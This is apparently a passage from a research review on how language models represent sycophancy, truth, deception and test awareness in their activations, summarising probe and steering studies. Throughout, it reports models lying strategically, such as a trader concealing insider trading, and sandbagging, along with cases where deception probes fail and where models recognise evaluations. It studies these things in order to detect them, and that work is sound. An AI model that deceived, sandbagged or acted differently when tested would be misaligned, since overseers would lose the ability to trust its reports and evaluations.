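In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy by motive instead. They gave Gemma 2 9B system prompts describing three kinds of person, and compared each with a neutral description in 948 situations involving social pressure. They measured how much of each description's effect they could reproduce by adding the average change in activation it caused, keeping only the first one or eight principal components. They also disabled 96 attention heads one at a time.

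| Mode | Reason for agreeing | Effect with one component | Effect with eight | Heads that mattered mainly for this mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive affiliative (PA) | Warmth and harmony | 65% | 86% | 26 |
| Strategic ingratiation (SI) | Winning approval | 36% | 98% | 0 |
| Defensive conflict-avoidant (DCA) | Avoiding conflict | 57% | 40% | 0 |

The modes were perfectly separable in the activations from layer 14 onwards, but an AI judge that read only the replies identified which of five system prompts had been used 58% of the time. The modes' representations did not match their circuits, as ingratiation had the most compact representation but no attention heads of its own, while the affiliative mode had a less compact representation and 26 heads of its own.

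Each test of ingratiation added one fixed vector, and using more components only brought that vector closer to the mode's full average change. The 98% result therefore suggests that a single direction is enough to induce ingratiation. The figures for the other two modes varied too much between situations to support a conclusion.

Removing up to 32 components had little effect on any mode, which Jain and colleagues attribute to redundancy. However, they removed the components at only one layer and only at the last token, so information from the description of the person could still reach later layers through earlier tokens.

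It is also doubtful that the three modes are separate kinds of sycophancy inside the model. Any three sufficiently different system prompts would probably produce separable activations. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 situations without these descriptions, and a new classifier distinguished the modes with 97% accuracy. But each mode had its own type of situation, such as a hostile colleague or a chance of promotion, so the classifier may have distinguished the situations rather than the modes. The mode directions from the two set-ups were also nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.12.

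Within the original set-up, the average changes for different modes had cosines of 0.63 to 0.87. The shared neutral baseline raises these figures, as it does for the refusal categories. Even if the four underlying activations were perpendicular and equally long, the cosines would be 0.5. The similarity above 0.5 suggests a shared component, which could represent sycophancy or a less candid character.

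### One broad concept or several narrow ones

The evidence favours treating sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as separate behaviours. Either can occur without the other, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and steering one has little effect on the other. Refusals given for different reasons are more closely related, because they share a component that can be largely removed by intervening on one direction. No study described here has found a comparable shared component for agreement and praise.

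The case for separate directions is weaker for flattery that models produce on their own. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by Vennemeyer's group, reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what the user produced. Such praise is closer to agreement than "You are brilliant" is, because calling a flawed essay excellent also endorses a false belief about it. A stronger test would be to find a direction from a model's own flattering replies and check whether ablating it also reduces agreement with false claims.

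It is still unclear whether agreement and praise are each one-dimensional. One direction can induce praise, at least when the model has to complete a sentence about the user. A single direction for giving way to the user seems to cover both facts and opinions in Gemma 3 12B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. No published work appears to have measured the steering dimensionality of any kind of sycophancy.

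Baez and colleagues ran the closest experiment, comparing one combined vector with separate factual and opinion vectors in Llama. The combined vector reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies became unclear. With two vectors, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. The second vector helped more with opinions, though some improvement was likely anyway because the researchers could choose from more combinations of steering strengths.

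## Deception and truthfulness: how far one direction carries

One explanation of sycophantic agreement assumed that a model represents whether a reply is true. Researchers have looked for this representation mainly to build a lie detector. But a detector that seems to catch lies could be responding to whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model intends to mislead.

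### Falsehood, belief and intent

The three usually go together, but they can come apart.

| Output | True? | Does the model believe it? | Does it aim to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest mistake | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary lie | No | No | Yes |
| Attempted lie by a mistaken model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misleading half-truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A villain's false claim in a story | No | No | No |

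Correct answers and ordinary lies differ in all three columns, so a direction computed by contrasting them could represent any of those properties or a mixture. Intent is the hardest to establish, and researchers usually infer it from the set-up, such as an instruction to deceive or a goal that a lie would serve.

Models seem to treat lies differently from other falsehoods. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and classifies its answers, without using activations. The detector did not simply respond to factual errors, but it could give a false alarm when a prompt had told the model to lie and the model had not yet done so. It therefore seems to detect a disposition to lie more than the falsity of a particular statement.

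### A single direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the simplest of the three, factual truth, in versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used short, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". To find where the model represents whether a statement is true, they took a prompt that asks whether Chicago is in Canada and swapped in activations from the same prompt about Toronto. Swaps at the end of the statement changed whether the model labeled it true, so they took their measurements there.

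In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups, and probes transferred well between topics. A probe trained on comparisons of numbers was over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The probes were not just detecting likely text. Among negated statements, the false ones tend to be more probable, since "Paris is not in" is most likely to continue with "France". On datasets with this pattern, probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones.

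Marks and Tegmark then moved activations along directions computed from city statements and their negations, and checked whether the model changed its verdict on the Spanish words. A score of 0 means no effect. A score of 1 means that the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or judged true statements to be false as confidently as it normally does false ones.

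| Model | Direction | False treated as true | True treated as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| | Logistic regression probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | Difference in means | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Logistic regression probe | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The two kinds of direction classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so classification accuracy doesn't explain the difference in their effects. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction because the tilt avoids interference from other features.

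One control weakens the causal evidence. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction given by the difference in means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was poor at classifying statements as true or false. A direction can therefore change whether a model labels a statement true without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

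In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false city statements was roughly opposite to the one for their negations. The two were about perpendicular in layer 12 and aligned in later layers. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can therefore fail on negated ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann had already found with earlier truth probes. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the models also represent whether two things are closely associated, as Paris and France are whether or not the statement contains "not".

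### A second direction that flips with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this failure into a two-dimensional account. One direction, t_G, separates true from false statements of both kinds. The other, t_P, separates them too, but its sign flips when the statement is negated. If τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

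x = τ t_G + τπ t_P

Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and the signal along t_P is twice as strong as the signal along the other. A probe trained only on affirmative statements then learns the direction (1, 2), while one trained on both affirmative and negated statements learns (1, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
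| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe misclassifies every negated statement, while the second classifies every statement correctly. The second entry is positive for both statements that pair Paris with France, so it behaves like the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

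In this example, truth varies along two dimensions, but a single direction is enough to detect it. That direction is the difference in means between all true and all false statements, where the parts that flip between affirmative and negated statements cancel. Removing one direction also hides the truth label from linear probes on the pooled statements, but hiding it within the affirmative and negated statements separately requires removing two.

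The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is −0.6. It follows the same formula as the cosine between genuine and sycophantic agreement, with t_G and t_P replacing the agreement and truth signals. A probe trained on affirmative statements gives reversed answers on negated ones if t_P is longer than t_G, performs at chance if they are equally long, and works if t_G is longer.

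In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional structure in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. They used it to build a classifier, which they trained on simple statements and tested on 52 scenarios from Pacchiardi and colleagues in which the model itself wrote true or false replies. According to a forum summary of the paper, the classifier was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. A truth direction can therefore help catch lies, at least when they are plain falsehoods.

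A reader of the summary asked whether t_G is a feature the model uses or a combination of several that happen to agree on the training data. For instance, an English dataset would not reveal a component that flipped on French text. Bürger replied that the experiments could not rule out such a combination, though t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement and the lying scenarios.

### The count depends on the layer

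Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reproduced the negation effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so when it compared a true negated statement with a false one, it ranked them the wrong way round about 92% of the time. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.415, so by the same formula the flipping signal was about 1.6 times as strong as the general one.

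In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both signals in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for 9%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, t_G had overtaken t_P, which then weakened. Probes trained on affirmative statements showed a similar pattern. Their AUROCs on negated statements were near 0 in layers 4 to 10 and good from the middle layers on.

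Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth. This matches the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama 2. Plausibly, the model first computes whether the city and the country belong together, and later applies the negation. If so, the second dimension belongs to an intermediate step.

Vicidomini claims that truth occupies more dimensions when a model has less knowledge. The evidence is a comparison between a full linear probe and a single axis, the strongest direction among the differences between paired true and false sentences.

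| Statements | AUROC of the axis | AUROC of the full probe |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| Facts the model often doesn't know | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Mixture of two datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The gap shows that the axis is often not the best direction for detection, especially on mixed material. It doesn't measure the number of dimensions, because the full probe also reads a single direction. When Vicidomini read activations at the last word instead of at the full stop after it, the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, probably because the activation at the last word mostly reflects which word it is.

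### When truth probes stop working

Probes can also fail because the model has not computed whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained and tested on this task was almost perfect when the list had two cities, but its AUROC was about 0.75 when the list had five. Most of the decline occurred between two and three cities. The model could identify where the cities were, so the problem was apparently unreliable counting. No truth direction can recover an answer that the model has not computed, so such failures are not evidence about the number of dimensions.

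The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the resulting directions had low cosine similarity to those from the bare statements. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Adding the question also improved transfer, with probes trained on arithmetic becoming almost perfect on simple facts. Judging a statement may involve a different direction from merely reading it, or the question may strengthen a signal that is otherwise weak.

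In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. In their small artificial model, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so tracking the difference improves prediction. If larger models learn truth this way, the direction may partly describe the kind of text a statement appears in, which need not match what the model itself would assert.

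### Whether different truths share a direction

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that the truth directions of different tasks are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that models have no common truth direction. However, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) found that a single boundary between correct and incorrect outputs transferred much better when it was trained on more than 40 datasets.

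Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both views can be right because models have general truth directions alongside specialised ones. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

They also explain why probes with low cosine similarity may still transfer. Their activations had 8,192 entries but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and a probe's weights along the remaining directions hardly affect its scores. They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

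cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

For example, the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the data has a variance of 1 in the first entry and 0.0001 in the second, weighting by variance raises the cosine to 0.995, so the probes rank the data almost identically. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. So nearly perpendicular probes are weak evidence for separate truth dimensions unless they also produce different scores.

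Ying and colleagues used a version of iterative nullspace projection to isolate general and specialised directions. They extracted five perpendicular directions that each worked across all the domains, then others that worked on only some domains or on one. These numbers don't establish how many dimensions there are, because this kind of procedure can keep finding directions even when a single projection would be enough, as it did with gender. Some of the specialised directions classified their own domain accurately but were close to chance on the others, which is better evidence that specialised directions exist.

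### Detecting deception with one probe

Truth probes are mostly applied to statements the model didn't write. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes can detect deception in the model's own replies, again in Llama 3.3 70B. The paper tried two training sets. One consisted of replies to role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. In the other, the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, and the reply was the beginning of a true fact.

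The second set separates intent from truth unusually well. Both versions of a reply contain the same words, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and neither contains anything false yet. A probe that distinguishes them must be detecting something about the context. That could be a plan to finish the sentence deceptively, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped, or just the prompt's mention of deception.

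*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* tested its probes in settings closer to real deception. In one, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). According to a forum post about the work, the AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

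These results show that one direction, learned from simple examples, can detect several kinds of deception in a large model. But the sandbagging prompts also told the model to underperform, so the sandbagging results may reflect that instruction. This explanation is less likely for the insider-trading results, where the model itself chose what to report.

### Fifteen components but one direction

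The same kinds of data gave much worse results in a smaller model. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B, using each reply's average activation at layer 15. After dropping ambiguous replies, they had 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones for training. They applied the probe to three other datasets: the trader's reports about a deal, its answers when later asked to confirm that it had not used inside information, and sandbagging.

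To find out why the probe transferred unevenly, they computed the 100 strongest principal components of the training activations. Probes trained directly on each new dataset within these components did well, so the components contained the necessary information. They then built a smaller set one component at a time. At each step, they trained a probe on role-playing data using the components already chosen plus one candidate, and kept the candidate that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset.

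| | Trading report | Trading confirmation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, full activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe, chosen components | 0.929 | Little room to improve | 0.832 |
| Average number of components chosen | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Probe trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The final probe reads one direction, a weighted sum of the chosen components. Choosing components only limits which direction the probe can learn, so it doesn't show that deception occupies 8 to 15 dimensions in this model.

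A small example shows how this can help. Suppose the first entry of an activation measures blunt denial and the second measures evasiveness. In the role-playing data, deceptive replies are at (2, 1) and honest ones at (−2, −1), so the probe uses the direction (2, 1). In the new data, deceptive replies avoid blunt denials and are at (−1, 1), while honest ones are at (1, −1). The probe now wrongly scores deceptive replies below honest ones, at −1 and 1. A probe without the first entry still uses one direction, but it cannot rely on the misleading cue, so it scores deceptive replies at 1 and honest ones at −1.

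The number of components also depends on the choice of axes. A single direction spread evenly over ten principal components counts as ten, but it would count as one if an axis pointed along it. The search stopped when no further component raised the AUROC by more than 0.001, and a different cut-off would have given a different number.

The choice of components also relied on labelled examples from the new dataset, so Yoo and Skapars call the results an upper bound on transfer. They scored each probe on examples held back from the search, so the results are not simply overfitted. When the search used all the data from each of the three datasets, it chose no component for all three. The two trading datasets had none in common, the trading reports and sandbagging shared three, and the trading confirmations and sandbagging shared two. A common deception subspace should have produced more overlap,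 although several sets of components may work equally well.

Simpler ways to choose components did not match the search. The components with the largest variance did poorly on the two harder datasets. Those with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than that probe did, which suggests that the probe had relied on cues specific to role-playing. A third method chose components by their weights in a probe trained on sandbagging. When a new probe was trained on role-playing using only those components, it did worse than chance on sandbagging. This can happen when a component is useful in both datasets but indicates deception in one and honesty in the other.

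Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without any data from the new settings. They had a language model read the examples at either end of each component, describe the contrast, and rate how widely it would apply to deception. Using the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. One of them contrasted deflecting a question with giving details, which is plausibly more general than saying "No". These descriptions are guesses from a few examples, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether changing any of the components affects the model's behavior.

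### A shared signature of instructed lies

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports nearly the opposite, a deception signature that transfers across model families, ways of lying and languages. Neither of the paper's two measures shows how many dimensions deception occupies.

The first is "residual rank". It takes the activations of all the tokens in a text, finds the directions along which they are largest, and computes the share left over after the strongest eight:

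residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σs are the singular values of the activation matrix, in order of size. Nyoma trained GPT-2 models to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and compared them with models trained to give the same wrong answers without learning the right ones. The residual rank was more than twice as high for the triggered lies as for the comparison models' wrong answers, which Nyoma attributes to a conflict between the answer the model learned and the one it outputs.

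Prompt length could also explain the difference. A text with eight tokens or fewer always has a residual rank of 0. If all singular values were equal, the residual rank would be 0.20 with 10 tokens and 0.33 with 12. Only the triggered prompts included the trigger's tokens, and a few extra tokens could produce much of the gap in texts this short.

Nyoma tested for this in Qwen2.5 1.5B by padding the honest prompts with neutral filler until they were as long as the lying ones. The lies still had the higher residual rank on all 20 facts, though the ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33. But the filler repeated the same word, and repeated words tend to have similar activations, so the padded prompts matched the lying ones in length but not in the variety of their tokens.

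The second measure is a linear probe. Models from different families have activations of different lengths, so Nyoma represented each activation by its cosines with those of 48 neutral prompts, which gives every model a list of 48 numbers. These were the main results:

| Change between training and test | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 |
| Model family and way of eliciting the lie | 0.821 |
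| Language, from English to four others | 1.000 |

How the lies arose matters more than these figures. In both formats, the prompt instructed the model to deceive. In one, it had to play a fiction game in which a fact was wrong and stay in character. In the other, it had to win a bluffing game by making the user believe a falsehood that it invented itself. When Nyoma only applied social pressure to a Qwen model, the model gave in on just one of 27 facts it knew.

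A probe that detected instructions to say something false could therefore produce much of the transfer. Such an instruction means the same thing in another language, and models from different families could represent it similarly because they all learned to follow instructions. The bluffing game had a better control, a prompt that told the model to help a teammate with the same fact. This control rules out an effect of games in general, but not an effect of being told to deceive.

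Controlling for length also weakened transfer between model families. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. But the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost everything backwards. Nyoma leaves this case unresolved but notes that Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler.

The two papers reach different conclusions, but their results may be compatible. Nyoma varied the facts, the language and the model but almost always told the model to lie, while Yoo and Skapars kept the model fixed and varied the situation in which it deceived. One direction could therefore cover most instructed lies and still miss deception in other situations, such as a trader's misleading report.

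### Lies that look different to a probe

Ying and colleagues tested two kinds of lie that separate truth from deception more sharply. For sycophantic lies, they recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a claim that the user was an expert who favoured another answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the rules of the role-play and counted as the lie.

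Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth almost completely failed on both, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on the inverted lies had an AUROC of 0.28 on the ordinary statements, as expected if it had partly learned to recognise truth with the labels reversed. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each.

The four-point example shows how a single direction can do this if "ordinary context" replaces "affirmative" and "pretending to be dishonest" replaces "negated". One coordinate then encodes whether a statement is true. The other encodes whether the statement fits the context, so its relation to truth flips under pretence. A probe trained only on ordinary statements may use either coordinate or both, because the two always agree on those statements. Adding examples of pretence forces the probe to use the second. The joint probe therefore shows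 that the activations contain a direction that fits all these labels, but the model may not use that direction as a general signal of dishonesty.

Chat training may be part of why sycophantic lies are hard to detect. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only about 0.6 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods in activation space. A model that switches answers might also have come to believe the supposed expert, in which case its answer would be a mistake mislabeled as a lie.

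*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses two test sets that help separate intent from content. In the first, the honest and deceptive versions have identical questions and answers, and only the situation described beforehand makes the answer a lie. In the second, the situation is the same and the answers differ. A detector of false content can succeed on the second set but not on the first, so comparing the two is more informative than adding datasets in which false answers and deceptive situations always occur together.

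Lies of omission remain largely untested. The closest test is the trading reports, in which the trader can mislead by leaving out the inside tip. The role-play probe in Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.706 on these reports, but the data do not separate omissions from false explanations. A truth direction should be of little help in detecting a pure omission, because everything the model says is true.

### Steering towards and away from lies

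None of this evidence shows what controls deception, so the number of controlling directions is still unknown. The causal evidence is stronger for truth than for deception. Marks and Tegmark used one direction to change whether a model classified a statement as true or false, and the cones found by Yu and colleagues contain many directions that flip yes/no answers about facts. But both experiments changed what the model classified as true, whereas a deceptive model classifies the statement correctly and misleads anyway.

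Nyoma tried to control whether Qwen2.5 1.5B lied, using a vector equal to the average difference between lying and honest activations. Adding the vector did not produce a plausible false answer for any of the eight test facts. All eight answers initially looked like lies because they lacked the right word, but they were incoherent or whimsical, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury. Subtracting the vector from lying runs never restored the truth either.

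Nyoma concludes that deception can be detected in a model's activations but not controlled by editing them. Eight facts and one small model are too little evidence for so broad a claim. The prompt still told the model to lie while the vector was being subtracted, so later layers could have picked up that instruction again from earlier tokens. The subtraction could also have failed because the signal is one-dimensional but only records the instruction and doesn't cause the lie, or because the decision to lie depends on several directions.

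Bajwa and Poesio found a milder gap between reading and steering in Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic regression gave the best directions for detecting deception, but the difference in means gave the best ones for steering it. They found the same pattern for recognising high-stakes situations but the reverse for sycophancy, and attribute this partly to the data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. Whether steering seemed to work could depend on whether they measured the model's judgement of a text or its own behaviour. So even within one model, "the deception direction" is not well defined unless one names the layer, the method and the task.

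Ying and colleagues compared general and specialised truth directions by steering Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions. They measured how much steering changed the difference between the log-probability of the right answer and that of a wrong one. Specialised directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specialised ones, and that a probe can read this combination even though the model never uses it.

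The effects are too small to settle this. If the figures are natural logarithms, the effects change the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 5% and 7%. The questions were also about facts, which favours directions computed from factual statements. The specialised direction for sycophancy lowered the score more than the general one did.

Sparse autoencoders have not produced a reliable control either. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents labelled as related to deception failed to prevent strategic lying, although latents did show distinctive patterns on prompts about insider trading. The paper offers two explanations: the automatic labels may be wrong, or strategic deception may be spread over computations that single latents do not capture. Only the second would mean that deception needs several directions. To distinguish between them, researchers would have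 to ablate growing sets of directions while a model lies strategically, and check at each step whether it starts to tell the truth or just becomes incoherent. No such experiment appears to have been published.

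## Situational awareness: telling a test from real use

Researchers study deception mostly in invented scenarios, and a model may represent that they are invented. This is one part of situational awareness, which is what a model represents about its own circumstances. Other parts are recognising that it is a language model, distinguishing between training, testing and deployment, and detecting interference with its internal processing. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), only one of the seven components of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a model can tell a test from real use. Models can also learn the parts separately. For example, *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes models trained to detect when someone has added a vector to their activations, which does not require them to recognise a test.

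Nearly all the geometric evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* distinguishes the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to consider unprompted whether it is a test and act on the answer. A probe that separates tests from real use is at most evidence of the ability.

### Directions that separate tests from real use

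Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* by reading the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They computed difference-in-means directions from six contrast sets at each of the model's 80 layers. In the set they eventually relied on, the user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the assistant answers yes in half the examples and no in the other half.

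The researchers tested the directions on SAD prompts that resembled either tests or real use. At the best layer for each set, the AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. The yes/no direction scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They chose the layers using the same prompts, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

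They then applied the yes/no direction to four datasets for studying deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, along with 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of the short lying scenarios. In the insider-trading and sandbagging data, deceptive transcripts also tended to score as more test-like than honest ones. A deception probe trained on such data could therefore partly detect evaluation awareness, and an evaluation-awareness probe could partly detect deception.

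Nguyen and colleagues told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence about deployment in the prompt recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model did not use its evaluation-awareness representation to underperform. This is plausible because the model only had to follow an instruction. Steering with sparse autoencoder latents recovered up to 25%, but a latent for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so some of the recovery may come from disturbing the model in general.

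Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and Nemotron families. They reused 16 prompt pairs from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The prompts in each pair are alike except that one mentions, for example, a real user and the other an AI evaluator. Heidari and colleagues computed each direction as the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of prompt at the last token, then tested it on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark.

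The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Random directions must average about 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3 and both versions are equally likely. Their scores also varied little, which is more informative because it means an arbitrary direction does not separate the two sets of prompts. The chosen direction could still be detecting topic, style or length, since MASK prompts also differ from real ones in these ways.

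The results were different for Nemotron, the largest model. At the last token, its direction had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but was close to chance in the rest. When the researchers averaged the scores over all the prompt's tokens, the middle layers ranked the two sets the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold set on mathematics and trivia benchmarks did worse than chance on MASK, so what the direction measured depended on the benchmark. The direction may combine two signals that agree on some benchmarks and conflict on others, as happened with truth in affirmative and negated statements. But Heidari and colleagues fitted only one direction per layer.

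They also followed the direction through the training of Olmo 3. The base models could already separate tests from real use, though less well. The base direction had a cosine similarity to the later ones of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. After supervised fine-tuning the direction barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between the remaining stages.

### Recognising the format instead of the test

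Test prompts often look different from everyday requests, for example by offering four lettered answers. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested whether probes detect only this difference. A standard probe for Llama 3.1 8B learned to separate benchmark questions from everyday requests of similar length. A second probe also learned from everyday requests rewritten as benchmark questions and from conversational test items. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

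| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Everyday requests | 0% | 0% |
| Everyday requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |

The standard probe responded almost entirely to the prompt's template rather than its style, because rewriting everyday requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. The other probe shows that one direction can fit all four groups.

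That direction may still not represent being in a test. All the everyday requests came from one collection of chats, so the probe could have learned the usual topics of those chats. The conversational test items were opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, which may contain no sign of a test. Neither probe classified any of 920 test prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test. Devbunova concludes that standard probes cannot isolate evaluation awareness, but does not conclude that models lack it.

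Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They trained probes on SAD prompts and tested them on reworded versions of other SAD prompts. The probes' AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, even though the rewording lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. But rewording a prompt keeps its subject and can keep much of its structure, whereas Devbunova put everyday requests into the format of a test. A probe that relied on subject or structure could therefore do well on the reworded prompts but fail on Devbunova's.

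### What models represent and what they say

A model can represent that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari and colleagues collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had another model score how clearly each reply showed awareness of being tested. In every model, at least 93.9% of the replies scored zero. The Spearman rank correlation between these scores and the probe's was at most 0.19 in absolute value across all models and layers.

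This number makes the disagreement look larger than it may be. If a share p of replies mention a test, and a probe ranks all of these above the rest, the correlation is still only

√(3p(1 − p))

About 5.4% of Qwen3 8B's replies scored above zero, so the highest possible correlation, counting each reply separately, would be 0.39. For Nemotron, 0.17% of replies scored above zero, and the limit would be 0.07. The same limit applies to random directions, so they are a fairer comparison. The probe did no better than the strongest random directions in four of the six models, and slightly better in Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3 7B.

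The measured rate of spoken awareness also depends on the scoring rubric. With a looser rubric, the same judge model found it in 57 to 67% of replies from the fine-tuned Olmo models, compared with 3 to 6% under the original. Most of the extra cases were about following a role or instructions. Among 80 such replies from four Qwen and Olmo models, only four explicitly referred to an evaluation.

Steering towards the evaluation side of the direction made models mention tests more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. A direction can therefore influence a model's output even if ordinary variation along the direction does not predict that output. Steering might also just make words about evaluators more likely, which the prompt pairs contained.

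In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) fitted their probe to reasoning that did or did not show signs of recognising a test. According to Nayan and colleagues, steering QwQ 32B along a single direction of this kind raised the rate at which it voiced awareness of being tested from 17.8% to 58.0%, or lowered it to 0.8%. It is not known whether this direction matches one computed from prompts, as in Heidari and colleagues' study.

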